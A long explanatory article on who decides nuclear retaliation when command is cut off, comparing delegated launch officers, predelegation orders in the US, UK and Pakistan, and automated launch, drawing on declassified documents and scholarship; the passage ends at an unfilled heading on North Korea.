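# Nuclear launch decisions when command is cut off: delegated missile officers compared with automated launch

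## The problem of retaliating when command is cut off

Nuclear-armed states threaten to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and generally only a political leader or a small group at the top can order it. This requires that the leader be alive and able to reach the forces. An attack could kill the leader or cut communications within minutes, so governments have to settle in advance who, or what, would then decide on retaliation. One option is to let military officers at a missile site or in a protected bunker judge whether to launch. Another is to let a computer program launch the missiles once certain conditions hold.

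In a hypothetical case, two officers are on duty in an underground launch centre. The lines to their headquarters have gone dead, the radio carries only noise, and instruments register what may be nuclear explosions. No launch order has arrived. If the capital has been destroyed, an order may never come, and the missiles will stay in their silos until the enemy destroys them or the war ends. But a severed cable and a faulty instrument could produce much the same signs inside the bunker, and if that is what happened, a launch would start the war the missiles are meant to prevent.

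### Why an attacker might aim at the command posts

A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends heavily on it, because an attacker who expects a second strike gains little by going first. Conversely, Feaver (2017) warned in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, that adversaries who think a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable have a strong incentive to strike early in any crisis.

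A decapitation attack kills the leaders who can order a nuclear launch, or cuts them off from their forces. It needs far fewer warheads than destroying the arsenal, which would require hitting every hardened silo and finding every mobile launcher and submarine. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that decapitation would take between 1 and 5 percent of the US or Soviet arsenal of the day, and thought 1 percent would probably be enough. Such an attack would destroy the organisation needed to direct the weapons, though many of the weapons would survive.

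In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of US nuclear weapons, Blair (2014) reports that numerous top-secret American studies, since declassified, had concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast had flight times of about six minutes, so they could destroy Washington before anyone had told the president.

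These are Cold War estimates, and governments have since spent heavily on sturdier communications, but the worry remains. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some counts, the US command and communications system now consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It also records concern in Congress about cyberattacks and about Russian and Chinese weapons that could disable satellites. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) argues that the US military's methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations during a nuclear attack.

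Decapitation is still a gamble for the attacker. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, points out that the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, with unusually good intelligence on where the leaders were. Many senior figures died, but the structure of government survived. This is some evidence that a state can survive losing its leaders. It is weaker evidence that a nuclear force could still retaliate, because a government can take days or weeks to replace its dead, and missiles under attack may not last that long.

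### How a launch order normally travels

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the process. If satellites detect the heat of missile launches, warning officers assess the data, and the Pentagon's command centre can bring the president into an emergency conference. The president chooses a strike option, perhaps from a book that a military aide carries, and proves his identity with a code card.

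The command centre then converts the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews receive it within seconds, compare its codes with a card from their safe, and turn their keys. Transmission could take a minute, and land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after crews receive the order.

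The president also has little time to decide. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine might take half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and choose a response.

Most of this route has backups. An airborne command post can take over from the Pentagon centre, and a second type of aircraft can relay orders to submarines, or launch the land-based missiles itself if the underground launch centres cannot. These aircraft can compensate for broken equipment, but not for the loss of everyone with the authority to order a launch.

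Russian control is also centralised, but it has an extra stage. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure and thinks today's is probably similar in its basics. After a validated alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, sets up a call that is believed to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they use portable terminals to send a preliminary command.

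In peacetime, the Russian system physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command switches on the channels through which a launch order could pass, but does not itself order a launch. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Russian territory. The leaders would order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decline.

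The General Staff holds the codes and sends out the launch order, according to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which treats the exact roles of the minister and the chief of staff as an open question. An older Federation of American Scientists page, *Strategic Command and Control*, goes further and describes the General Staff as able to launch with or without the politicians' permission. In both accounts, different people hold the legal right to order a launch and the practical ability to carry it out.

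The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order if there have been nuclear explosions and both the leadership and the General Staff's central post are gone. So the Soviet leaders could prepare for their own deaths without ordering a launch. The American procedure that Knight-Boyle describes has no such intermediate step.

### Always and never

Feaver called the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma, now its usual name. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating surprise attack. They must never be used otherwise, whether through accident, theft, error or disobedience. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to undermine the other. Feaver's own example is predelegation, which gives named commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without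 a fresh order. If commanders have both that permission and the capability to act on it, killing the president no longer prevents retaliation, but someone is also more likely to launch without authority or in confusion.

Steinbruner describes the same tension as one between positive control (making sure orders get through and forces obey them) and negative control (preventing unauthorised use). Negative control dominates in peacetime. A crisis pushes military organisations towards positive control, partly through planned alerts and partly through local adjustments that no one at the centre can fully foresee.

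A crew with a working line can meet both requirements by launching only on a valid order and treating silence as a no. Once the line fails, silence could mean that the leaders are alive and have ordered nothing, or that they are dead. A crew that keeps treating silence as a no will never start a war by mistake, but it will also fail to retaliate after a successful decapitation strike. If it instead treats silence together with apparent explosions as a yes, it can retaliate after such a strike but could start a war by mistake. Better communications make this situation rarer, but a crew already in it still has no rule that meets both requirements unless it can tell whether the leaders are alive.

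Engineers distinguish between fail-safe and fail-deadly systems. A fail-safe system goes to its harmless state when something breaks, like a train whose brakes clamp on when the air pressure drops. For nuclear weapons, the harmless state is no launch. A fail-deadly system is designed so that the loss of command leads towards a launch. It could be a machine, or a standing instruction to officers to fire if they hear nothing for six hours after an explosion. It could also remove only some of the barriers to a launch and leave the final step to a person.

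Fail-safe design is the right choice for a dropped bomb or a stolen warhead, but Feaver worries about a system that would "fail impotent", leaving a country with intact weapons and no way to use them. An attacker who knew of that weakness would know to target the command system.

### Launching before impact or after it

A state can try to avoid this problem by launching on warning, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. The president, or whoever holds the authority, is then still alive to make the decision, and communications still work. Winnefeld (2019) writes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that the United States developed this capability so that it could respond before an attack destroyed most of its nuclear forces, the command system and even the president.

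Launching on warning means deciding from sensor data alone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that around 1960 American planners doubted that US doctrine would permit an irrevocable launch based on a warning system. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued for dropping the option from the US war plan because the warning systems were not good enough, but his superiors kept it. That November, the North American air defence command received a false warning of attack.

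Defenders of the option reply that a president is free to wait and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. But Blair quotes Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, describing a planning system that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

Retaliation after impact rests on much better evidence than retaliation on warning, because a radar track can be an error, while several independently confirmed nuclear explosions are very hard to explain away. Waiting also gives leaders time to work out what has happened. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that it lowers the risk of answering a false alarm, though at a catastrophic human cost. Some doubt would remain even after impact. Podvig suggests that Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion go unanswered, presuming it was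 an accident.

Waiting for explosions to confirm a nuclear attack gives a state better evidence before it retaliates, but those explosions may kill everyone authorized to order the retaliation.

Analysts disagree about how far the superpowers planned to wait out an attack before retaliating. Blair argues that neither could wait, because both command systems were too fragile, and that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning after the United States did. Podvig disagrees about the Soviet Union. He writes that a high-level commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose what planners called a "deep second strike". In his account, Soviet radars gave too little notice for launch on warning, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the silos. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and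 that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

This is hard to settle because there are few written records of Soviet strategy. Podvig's version fits the two-stage procedure better, since holding back the launch order until explosions are confirmed is an odd design for a state that plans to launch on radar data. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on an incoming missile launch as a possible ground for nuclear use, though Podvig doubts that the underlying procedure has changed much. If his version of Soviet strategy is right, the Soviet Union particularly needed a way to retaliate after losing its leaders, because it planned to launch only after being hit.

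### Four possible answers

After communication lines fail, nobody can send the forces new instructions, so what they do next depends on arrangements made earlier. There are four basic arrangements, and real systems can combine them.

1. Do nothing until contact returns. The forces hold fire until a legitimate leader reaches them, which could take hours or days. This keeps faith with "never". It works as a second strike only if enough weapons survive the wait (submarines are the best candidates) and if someone eventually restores command.

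2. Pass authority to surviving senior commanders. A state can do this through predelegation, or by letting command move down a list as people die. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, think the ordinary US line of presidential succession too slow for a nuclear war, and doubt that more than a handful of the officials on it would be ready to manage one. Passing military command down the ranks is quicker but can produce what they call "multiple presidents", if links to a senior official come back and fail again while a subordinate is already in charge.

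3. Let local officers judge. The people on duty at a missile site or in a protected bunker decide whether the conditions for retaliation are met and whether to launch. They can do so only if they have the legal permission and the physical means as well, which many crews do not. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that systems which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

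4. Let a program launch. In an automated launch, the firing follows from a program's conditions with no further human decision once someone has switched the system on. Feaver told the Senate that the technology for removing people from the launch sequence had existed for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it foolhardy. North Korea may be an exception, at least on paper: under a law of 2022, as Bennett reads it, its weapons launch automatically when an attack endangers its command system. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic mode for its own last-resort system, Perimeter, but by Podvig's account never operated it that way and kept a human decision before the launch.

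## The permission, means and judgement a launch officer can hold

A state can give a launch officer any one of permission, means and judgement without the other two, though talk of "delegating" a launch decision tends to conflate them. Permission is the legal authority to order or carry out a launch. The means are the codes, keys and equipment without which a launch is physically impossible. Judgement is the power to decide whether the conditions for a launch hold and whether to launch.

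American missile crews of the 1960s had the means to launch their missiles without permission. Michael Boldrick commanded a crew in South Dakota from 1966 to 1970 that controlled Minuteman missiles, the silo-based type the United States still uses. In *Defense*, an article in Reason, he recalls that if two crews in the same squadron had conspired to launch, "no one could have stopped them". It was mainly the crews' own integrity that prevented this.

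The president can be in the opposite position, with full permission to launch but no means. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) explains that only the Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold the codes that go into a launch order, so a president who cannot reach any of them cannot have an order sent.

Judgement can also be separate from permission and means. Early-warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary assessment of whether North America is under missile attack. They judge the evidence but cannot order or carry out a launch. A missile crew that has just received a valid order has permission and means, but it judges only whether the order is genuine.

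### Two officers, two keys and a second vote

A Minuteman crew is two officers in an underground launch centre. Bruce Blair, who later became a leading scholar of nuclear command, served on one in the early 1970s. According to *Bruce Blair*, a National Park Service profile with interviews, his centre was responsible for ten missiles and served as backup for forty more.

The crew checks a launch order against the codes in its safe, which also holds the two launch keys. According to the Park Service's historical study *Minuteman Missle*, each officer put a personal padlock on the safe at the start of a shift, so neither could open it alone. In Boldrick's day each centre had only half of the authentication code. If its half matched the message, the crew had to contact a centre with the other half before treating the order as valid.

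Next the crew has to enable the missiles, making them ready to accept a launch command. This takes an unlock code, which comes from outside in the launch order. An Air Force codes officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. The keys have no effect until the missiles are enabled. In the centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, and the officers had to turn them in unison.

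The two keys together produce a single launch vote. The missiles need a second vote, from another launch centre or an airborne command post, so one rogue crew cannot launch them by itself. One crew also has limited power to block an authorised launch, because several centres together can override it.

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the second crew's vote as another authority concurring in the launch. That wording may overstate the crew's independence, since it runs the same checks on the same message. Its vote therefore protects well against a single disloyal or confused crew, but poorly against a mistaken order with the correct codes.

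### Coded locks and the eight zeros

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon is usually called a permissive action link, though strictly the term covers only a lock inside the weapon. A lock on the missile's launch equipment is a use-control system. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, thinks that confusing the two has muddled the history. In his account, the United States first wanted permissive action links because of its weapons in allied countries, particularly West Germany, and not because of missile crews on American soil. The concern was that an ally might seize a weapon, an invading army might capture one, or a junior officer about to be overrun might fire one in desperation.

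Coded locks came later to the long-range forces. Blair dates them to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silo-based missiles and 1997 for submarines. If he is right, American submarine crews did not need an unlock code from outside at any point in the Cold War.

The Minuteman date has long been disputed. In 2004 Blair claimed that the missiles had an unlock code before 1977, but that the Air Force had set it to eight zeros and told the crews. He thought the Air Force worried more about delays to a proper launch than about an improper one. The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's answer that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile.

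Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. One from 1973 shows a panel with eight dials, all at zero under normal conditions. The launch checklist of the time has no step for entering any other code, though a checklist from 1978 does. He also quoted the official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force. According to that history, the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre.

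The reason was that the command wanted to save money on crews by letting one officer sleep during a shift. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a code from outside would make up for it. The Park Service's study supports the timing, since it records that crews moved to a single 24-hour shift in July 1977.

The manuals do not quite prove that the dials would have been set to zero during a real launch. Blair relies on his own memory and that of other former crew members for that, although it is hard to see what else the dials would have shown, since there was no step for changing them. The command's history is stronger evidence on a more important point, which is that a launch centre contained everything it needed to enable its missiles before 1977 but not afterwards, whatever the digits were. The denial that Nextgov quotes concerns only the digits and does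 not address this change.

Many crews disliked the new locks, and Boldrick writes that some took them as an attack on their integrity. Crews also objected that the code adds time and that, if a single digit arrives wrong, they cannot carry out even a valid order from the president. A coded lock therefore helps prevent unauthorized launch but makes it less certain that a valid order can be carried out. This drawback is greatest when communications are already failing.

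### What a cut-off crew can do

In 1970, two officers in a Minuteman launch centre who lost communications and saw signs of nuclear explosions could have chosen to launch if a second crew agreed. Today they could not, even if they were sure Washington had been destroyed, because their missiles will not respond to the keys without an unlock code, which comes with the launch order. They can try other channels, call neighbouring centres, look after the missiles and wait.

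The crew's own silence does not cause a launch either. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that the crew must answer a prompt every six hours. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system treats the crew as dead and the missiles become ready to take a launch command from an aircraft. A valid launch code must still come from outside, so the crew's death changes who can transmit a launch command without lowering the authority needed to send one. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian quoted in the article, adds that any other launch centre can answer the prompt, and that a failure to answer leads to further inquiries.

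A president's order for a limited strike normally carries a selective code, which works only for particular missiles and targets. But in *Right of Launch*, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) imagine a president who is about to board a helicopter, fears losing contact, and might also release a universal code, which would let crews fire all their weapons. If communications then failed, submarine and missile crews would have the means to continue without new permission.

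Taking the code back would be slow, because replacing codes at a missile base often takes a full day and some submarines might need weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues use this hypothetical scenario to argue for relying less on limited nuclear strikes, but it also describes a plausible way for a government to give officers the means to launch without ever choosing to delegate the launch decision.

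### Delegation to a general in the air

American planners prepared for the loss of ground command by putting a senior officer in an aircraft rather than giving more power to the missile sites. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times. It was nicknamed Looking Glass because it mirrored the work of the command posts on the ground. Since 1990 the aircraft has stood alert on the ground or in the air, according to U.S. Strategic Command's 2011 fact sheet *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)*. The Navy took over the mission in 1998, and the Air Force has recently taken it back, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports.

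A general or admiral commands the staff on board. *Nuclear enterprise experts train and attend symposium* (Webb, 2012) reports that about 30 such officers had the training to take command of US strategic forces if an attack degraded or destroyed the ground centres. The aircraft also carries the airborne launch control system, radio equipment that can send launch commands straight to the missiles in their silos. It can supply a missing second vote or replace the launch centres entirely. The United States can therefore retaliate with its land-based missiles even if the crews are dead, so it has less reason to let those crews decide on a launch themselves.

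The senior officer in the aircraft is also better placed to judge than two lieutenants in a bunker, who have no comparable staff. The senior officer's staff includes one officer who prepares threat assessments, another who analyses the effects of nuclear explosions and fallout, and a third member who tracks every strategic weapon in the arsenal.

Until 1991 the United States also had rockets that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. They could broadcast a launch order across the missile fields if other links failed. Boldrick stresses that someone in command had to decide to use this system, so it was not automatic.

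This equipment doesn't determine whether the general may order a launch. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Doomsday Plane* (2021) reports that the officer on board originally had legal authority to order nuclear counterstrikes if the command structure on the ground was lost. That fits Blair's account of declassified documents in which successive presidents gave conditional launch authority to generals and admirals, some only mid-grade. His 2018 article says this practice ended with the Cold War. Strategic Command's fact sheet says the forces will act only "in the precise manner dictated by the president", which, taken literally, would still allow a general to act on instructions a president had left in advance.

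### The officer with a checklist

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training to be a Minuteman launch officer. He told Radiolab (2017) he remembered being taught that each launch officer directly controlled more firepower than all the generals in the history of war. He asked how he could know that an order to launch was lawful and came from a sane president. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that the Air Force pulled him out of the class and maintained that the answer was beyond his "need to know". "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being," Hering said. He appealed for two years and eventually had to leave the service.

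Hering had found a gap in the procedure. Blair explains that if the codes match, the crew assumes the order came from the president. Matching codes cannot show whether the president was sane, whether the order was lawful or whether an attack was really under way.

Blair experienced something of this in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, when an order to raise the alert level reached his launch centre in Montana. He decoded it and found it valid. He and his crewmate then opened the safe, took out the codes and keys, and strapped themselves into their chairs in case of a nearby explosion. They worried that a nuclear exchange might be starting, but Washington had raised the alert level to warn Moscow not to intervene. Blair later called the excitement "Pavlovian", the product of simulator sessions in which each alert led to the next.

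The Air Force also selects people for this kind of reliability. Its screening programme is meant to remove those who might launch without an order and, in Wiese's account, those less likely to turn their keys when ordered. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a former crew member on the Titan II, a larger missile of the same period, answered "Um, no" when asked whether he would have hesitated over a real order.

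An officer who does this job perfectly compares two sets of characters and turns a key if they match. A simple program could do the same, so it is fair to ask what the officer adds.

One possible answer is that a person can always refuse to turn a key, but other crews can outvote a crew that refuses, and an aircraft can bypass them all. Refusal by senior commanders may not help much either. In 2017 a former head of Strategic Command and the serving one both said publicly that officers could disobey an illegal nuclear order. Blair was not reassured, because a launch order normally goes from the Pentagon straight to the crews, and senior commanders who received it at the same moment would almost certainly be too late to stop it. He also noted that if disobedience worked as a safeguard, it might undermine civilian control of the weapons.

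An officer might also notice something that the checklist's writers did not foresee, such as a valid launch order on a day of international calm. A program checks only what its designers told it to check. The officer's presence is an advantage only if the officer may act on the doubt this raises, and Hering's treatment suggests that the Air Force did not want its crews to do so.

The most important difference is that in the American procedure, someone with authority has assessed the situation and chosen to launch before the order arrives. A human has therefore made the decision, even if the crew adds nothing to it. If the checklist instead held a fail-deadly instruction, such as firing after six hours of silence, an officer who had to obey it without question would effectively be part of an automated launch. The officer would still turn the key, but nobody would have decided from that day's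 evidence that a launch was warranted.

An officer at the controls therefore has real discretion only if the rules let the officer judge the facts, such as whether the country has suffered a nuclear attack, and allow the officer to hold fire if the answer is no. The officer also needs the means to launch, and a decision to hold fire must keep the missiles in their silos. A useful test is whether two conscientious officers with the same evidence could decide differently without either disobeying orders.

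A Minuteman crew fails this test. A Looking Glass general with conditional authority from a president could pass it if the conditions left room for interpretation. Even then, the value of discretion depends on what the officer can find out in the time available. An officer with a dead telephone and five minutes to decide may be free to refuse but have very little information to base the decision on.

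## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons, in the United States and elsewhere

A leader who gives advance permission to use nuclear weapons has to write down the conditions for their use before anyone knows what the emergency will look like. A commander who cannot reach that leader, perhaps years later, has to decide whether those conditions have been met. Careful drafting can narrow the commander's decision but cannot remove it.

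In the early 1990s, Feaver wrote about new nuclear states and distinguished two styles of command. Under assertive control, the centre keeps the codes and makes the decisions, which helps ensure that weapons are never used without authorisation. Under delegative control, subordinates can use the weapons without further help from the top, which helps ensure that the weapons can always be used when needed. He argued that a state leans towards delegation if it might lose its arsenal quickly, and towards assertive control if its leaders distrust their officers. A state can also move between styles as a crisis deepens.

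### Eisenhower's authorization

President Dwight Eisenhower began with air defence. In April 1956 he gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. On 22 May 1957 he approved a much broader authorization, which James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed the following year. According to Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, it covered three things:

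- defending the United States against attack by air or sea
- defending American forces abroad and in international waters against Soviet or Chinese bloc forces
- retaliating for a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

The authorization had no effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and Eisenhower approved them. Officials were still revising the text in May 1960.

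This authority went to very senior commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation. The 1957 text allowed the Pentagon to extend the authority no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but Eisenhower did not want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive it without his specific approval.

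At a meeting in June 1958 Eisenhower said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require "greater delegation". Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, adds that Eisenhower expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. Each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

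The released documents do not give this authority to missile crews. A crew that lost contact with its headquarters still had to wait for an order, though the order could now come from a general acting on the president's advance permission.

### What counted as an attack

Much of the drafting concerned the definition of "attack". An August 1958 draft defined it as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or to major American forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to slip into a large American harbour. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country.

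Eisenhower tested the wording with cases of his own that December. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his ships. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want to grow into something much larger. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the letter set out only principles and that each commander would get separate instructions.

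The later text excluded minor incidents. It required an enemy attack on the United States itself, or on major American forces with the evident aim of putting them out of action. Eisenhower still worried about "giving license" to commanders. In November 1959, after more than two years of drafting, he asked Quarles's successor, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" on the letter and spirit of the instructions.

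The text also left unclear whether it covered conventional attacks. Eisenhower asked in December 1958 whether the instructions applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Gordon Gray, replied that they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. As Burr points out, if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fitted NATO's plans at the time, which assumed early nuclear use in a large European battle.

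### When a commander could act alone

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains part of the order the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared for Strategic Air Command. The commander could act when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. He had to make sure nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor again.

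Retaliation for an attack on the United States also required that a nuclear attack had "in fact" occurred and that the commander had authenticated it through procedures the president had approved, so a loss of communications alone would not have been enough.

By contrast, the order for Atlantic Command, which survives in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all in an emergency. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if they all failed. The failure of communications thus served as evidence of the attack. This inference is risky, but a commander who has tried every channel has better grounds for it than one who has tried a single line.

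Censors have removed so much of the Atlantic order that it is unclear whether this assumption alone would have allowed retaliation. The surviving copies may also be superseded drafts, so the commanders may never have worked from this exact wording.

The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that they might receive a recall before they reached their targets. This gave the time limit on his authority a practical effect, because a president who regained contact an hour later could still stop the aircraft. With ballistic missiles, restored contact could only prevent further launches.

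### Kennedy, Johnson and Furtherance

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a large Soviet military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force. They were still in effect during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

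By January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought only the president should decide on retaliation. Fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended an updated version, code-named Furtherance, to President Johnson, who approved it on 26 March 1964.

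A commander also had to know whom to try to reach. Notes from a briefing that month listed the vice president after the president, followed by McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, so the officials planning for the president's death had effectively put McNamara next, although the speaker of the House was next in the legal line of succession.

The instructions became a political problem that autumn. Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, had raised the subject of predelegation, and Johnson answered in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and suggested admitting that instructions existed for some very specialised emergencies, but Johnson did not correct the record.

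Bundy's *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* briefed the president on the instructions by dividing them into four situations. Two concerned defence in the air or at sea, where commanders could fire without calling the president if the delay would let an imminent attack through.

In the other two cases, a commander had to try to reach the president first. After a nuclear attack on the United States, he had to make "every effort". After a major assault on American forces abroad, he had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command", so a general about to lose his army could stop trying sooner. He could then use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself.

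Bundy described the response to an attack on the United States as a strategic attack on the Soviet Union, but the actual orders covered more countries. General Andrew Goodpaster, a senior officer on the Joint Staff, explained in March 1964 that the target was every country in the "Sino-Soviet" bloc except Yugoslavia. China would have been a target even if the Soviet Union had attacked alone. Under the main American war plan, a president could already choose to spare China or some of the smaller Soviet allies, but a general standing in for a dead president under Furtherance could not (National Security Archive, 2018).

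The policy changed in October 1968. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) show Clark Clifford, by then the defense secretary, proposing three revisions:

- Commanders could respond against either the Soviet Union or China, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- They would have two documents instead of one. According to Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, the second summarised US nuclear agreements with other countries.

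Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the old orders "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

The revision made a needless catastrophe less likely, but it required more judgement from the commander. Under the old orders, he had to establish that an attack had occurred and that nobody above him could be reached. Under the new ones, he also had to work out who was responsible and whether the attack might be an accident, possibly with nobody left in Washington to ask. If he was unavailable, the revised orders allowed his authority to pass to a deputy, who would then have to make these judgements.

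### What is known about American practice today

Little public information covers the period after 1968. Burr found no evidence that showed whether President Nixon kept or changed Johnson's version. Blair's studies indicate that predelegation continued into at least the late 1980s, and he later wrote that it ended with the Cold War. In 1998, however, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements of predelegation still existed. The White House declined to comment.

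The other possibility is that the government now relies on keeping a legal successor to the president alive and in contact. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes an internal Strategic Command email from 2017 that gives this some support. According to the email, authority over nuclear weapons rests on the laws that determine who may exercise the president's powers. But an email about the law of succession probably wouldn't reveal a secret standing order to generals, so it does not rule one out.

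### Britain's letters of last resort

In Britain, each new prime minister handwrites a letter of final instructions to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board. The commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British state and killed the prime minister and the deputies chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

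The letters' contents are secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has described the options as they are generally understood. The prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, leave the decision to the commander, or place the submarine under an ally's command. These options give the commander very different amounts of power. A commander ordered to retaliate has to judge only whether Britain has really been destroyed, while one given discretion must also decide whether retaliation would be right. In either case, the crew can launch without a code from shore.

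Before opening the safe, the commander must go through a series of checks. Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is a sensible check because a national radio station does not depend on the navy's own communications. The commander also has time for the checks, since a submarine that the enemy cannot find can keep listening for days or weeks. Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, were for emergencies that left no time to ask for permission.

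### Pakistan and delegation on the battlefield

Vipin Narang, a political scientist, describes a looser and less certain arrangement in Pakistan. His *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) classes Pakistan's strategy as "asymmetric escalation", a threat to use nuclear weapons first to stop an invasion by India's larger conventional forces. For the threat to be believable, the weapons have to be ready near the fighting, where officers could easily lose contact with the capital.

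In peacetime, Pakistan keeps assertive control of its nuclear weapons. A central military organisation looks after them, and outside experts have generally believed that it stores warheads apart from their missiles. Narang argues that this would change in a serious crisis, as the army assembled the weapons, moved them into the field and gave field commanders more ability to use them. Pakistani officials reply that the National Command Authority, a body of senior political and military leaders, would always keep the decision to use them.

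The rules are secret, so Narang infers much from the strategy and the weapons. His inference is reasonable because Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of only about 60 kilometres, and an advancing army could overrun its launchers while they waited for orders. Feaver's two conditions also favour delegation, since the weapons would be vulnerable and the army that would receive authority already runs the arsenal. This doesn't show that Pakistan has signed orders like Eisenhower's, because it could give field units working weapons and still withhold permission to fire them.

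Pakistan's case resembles Eisenhower's rule for American forces abroad more than the British letters. Pakistani officers would be trying to stop a conventional invasion, quite possibly while their leaders were still alive.

### Does "automatic" mean a machine in North Korea?

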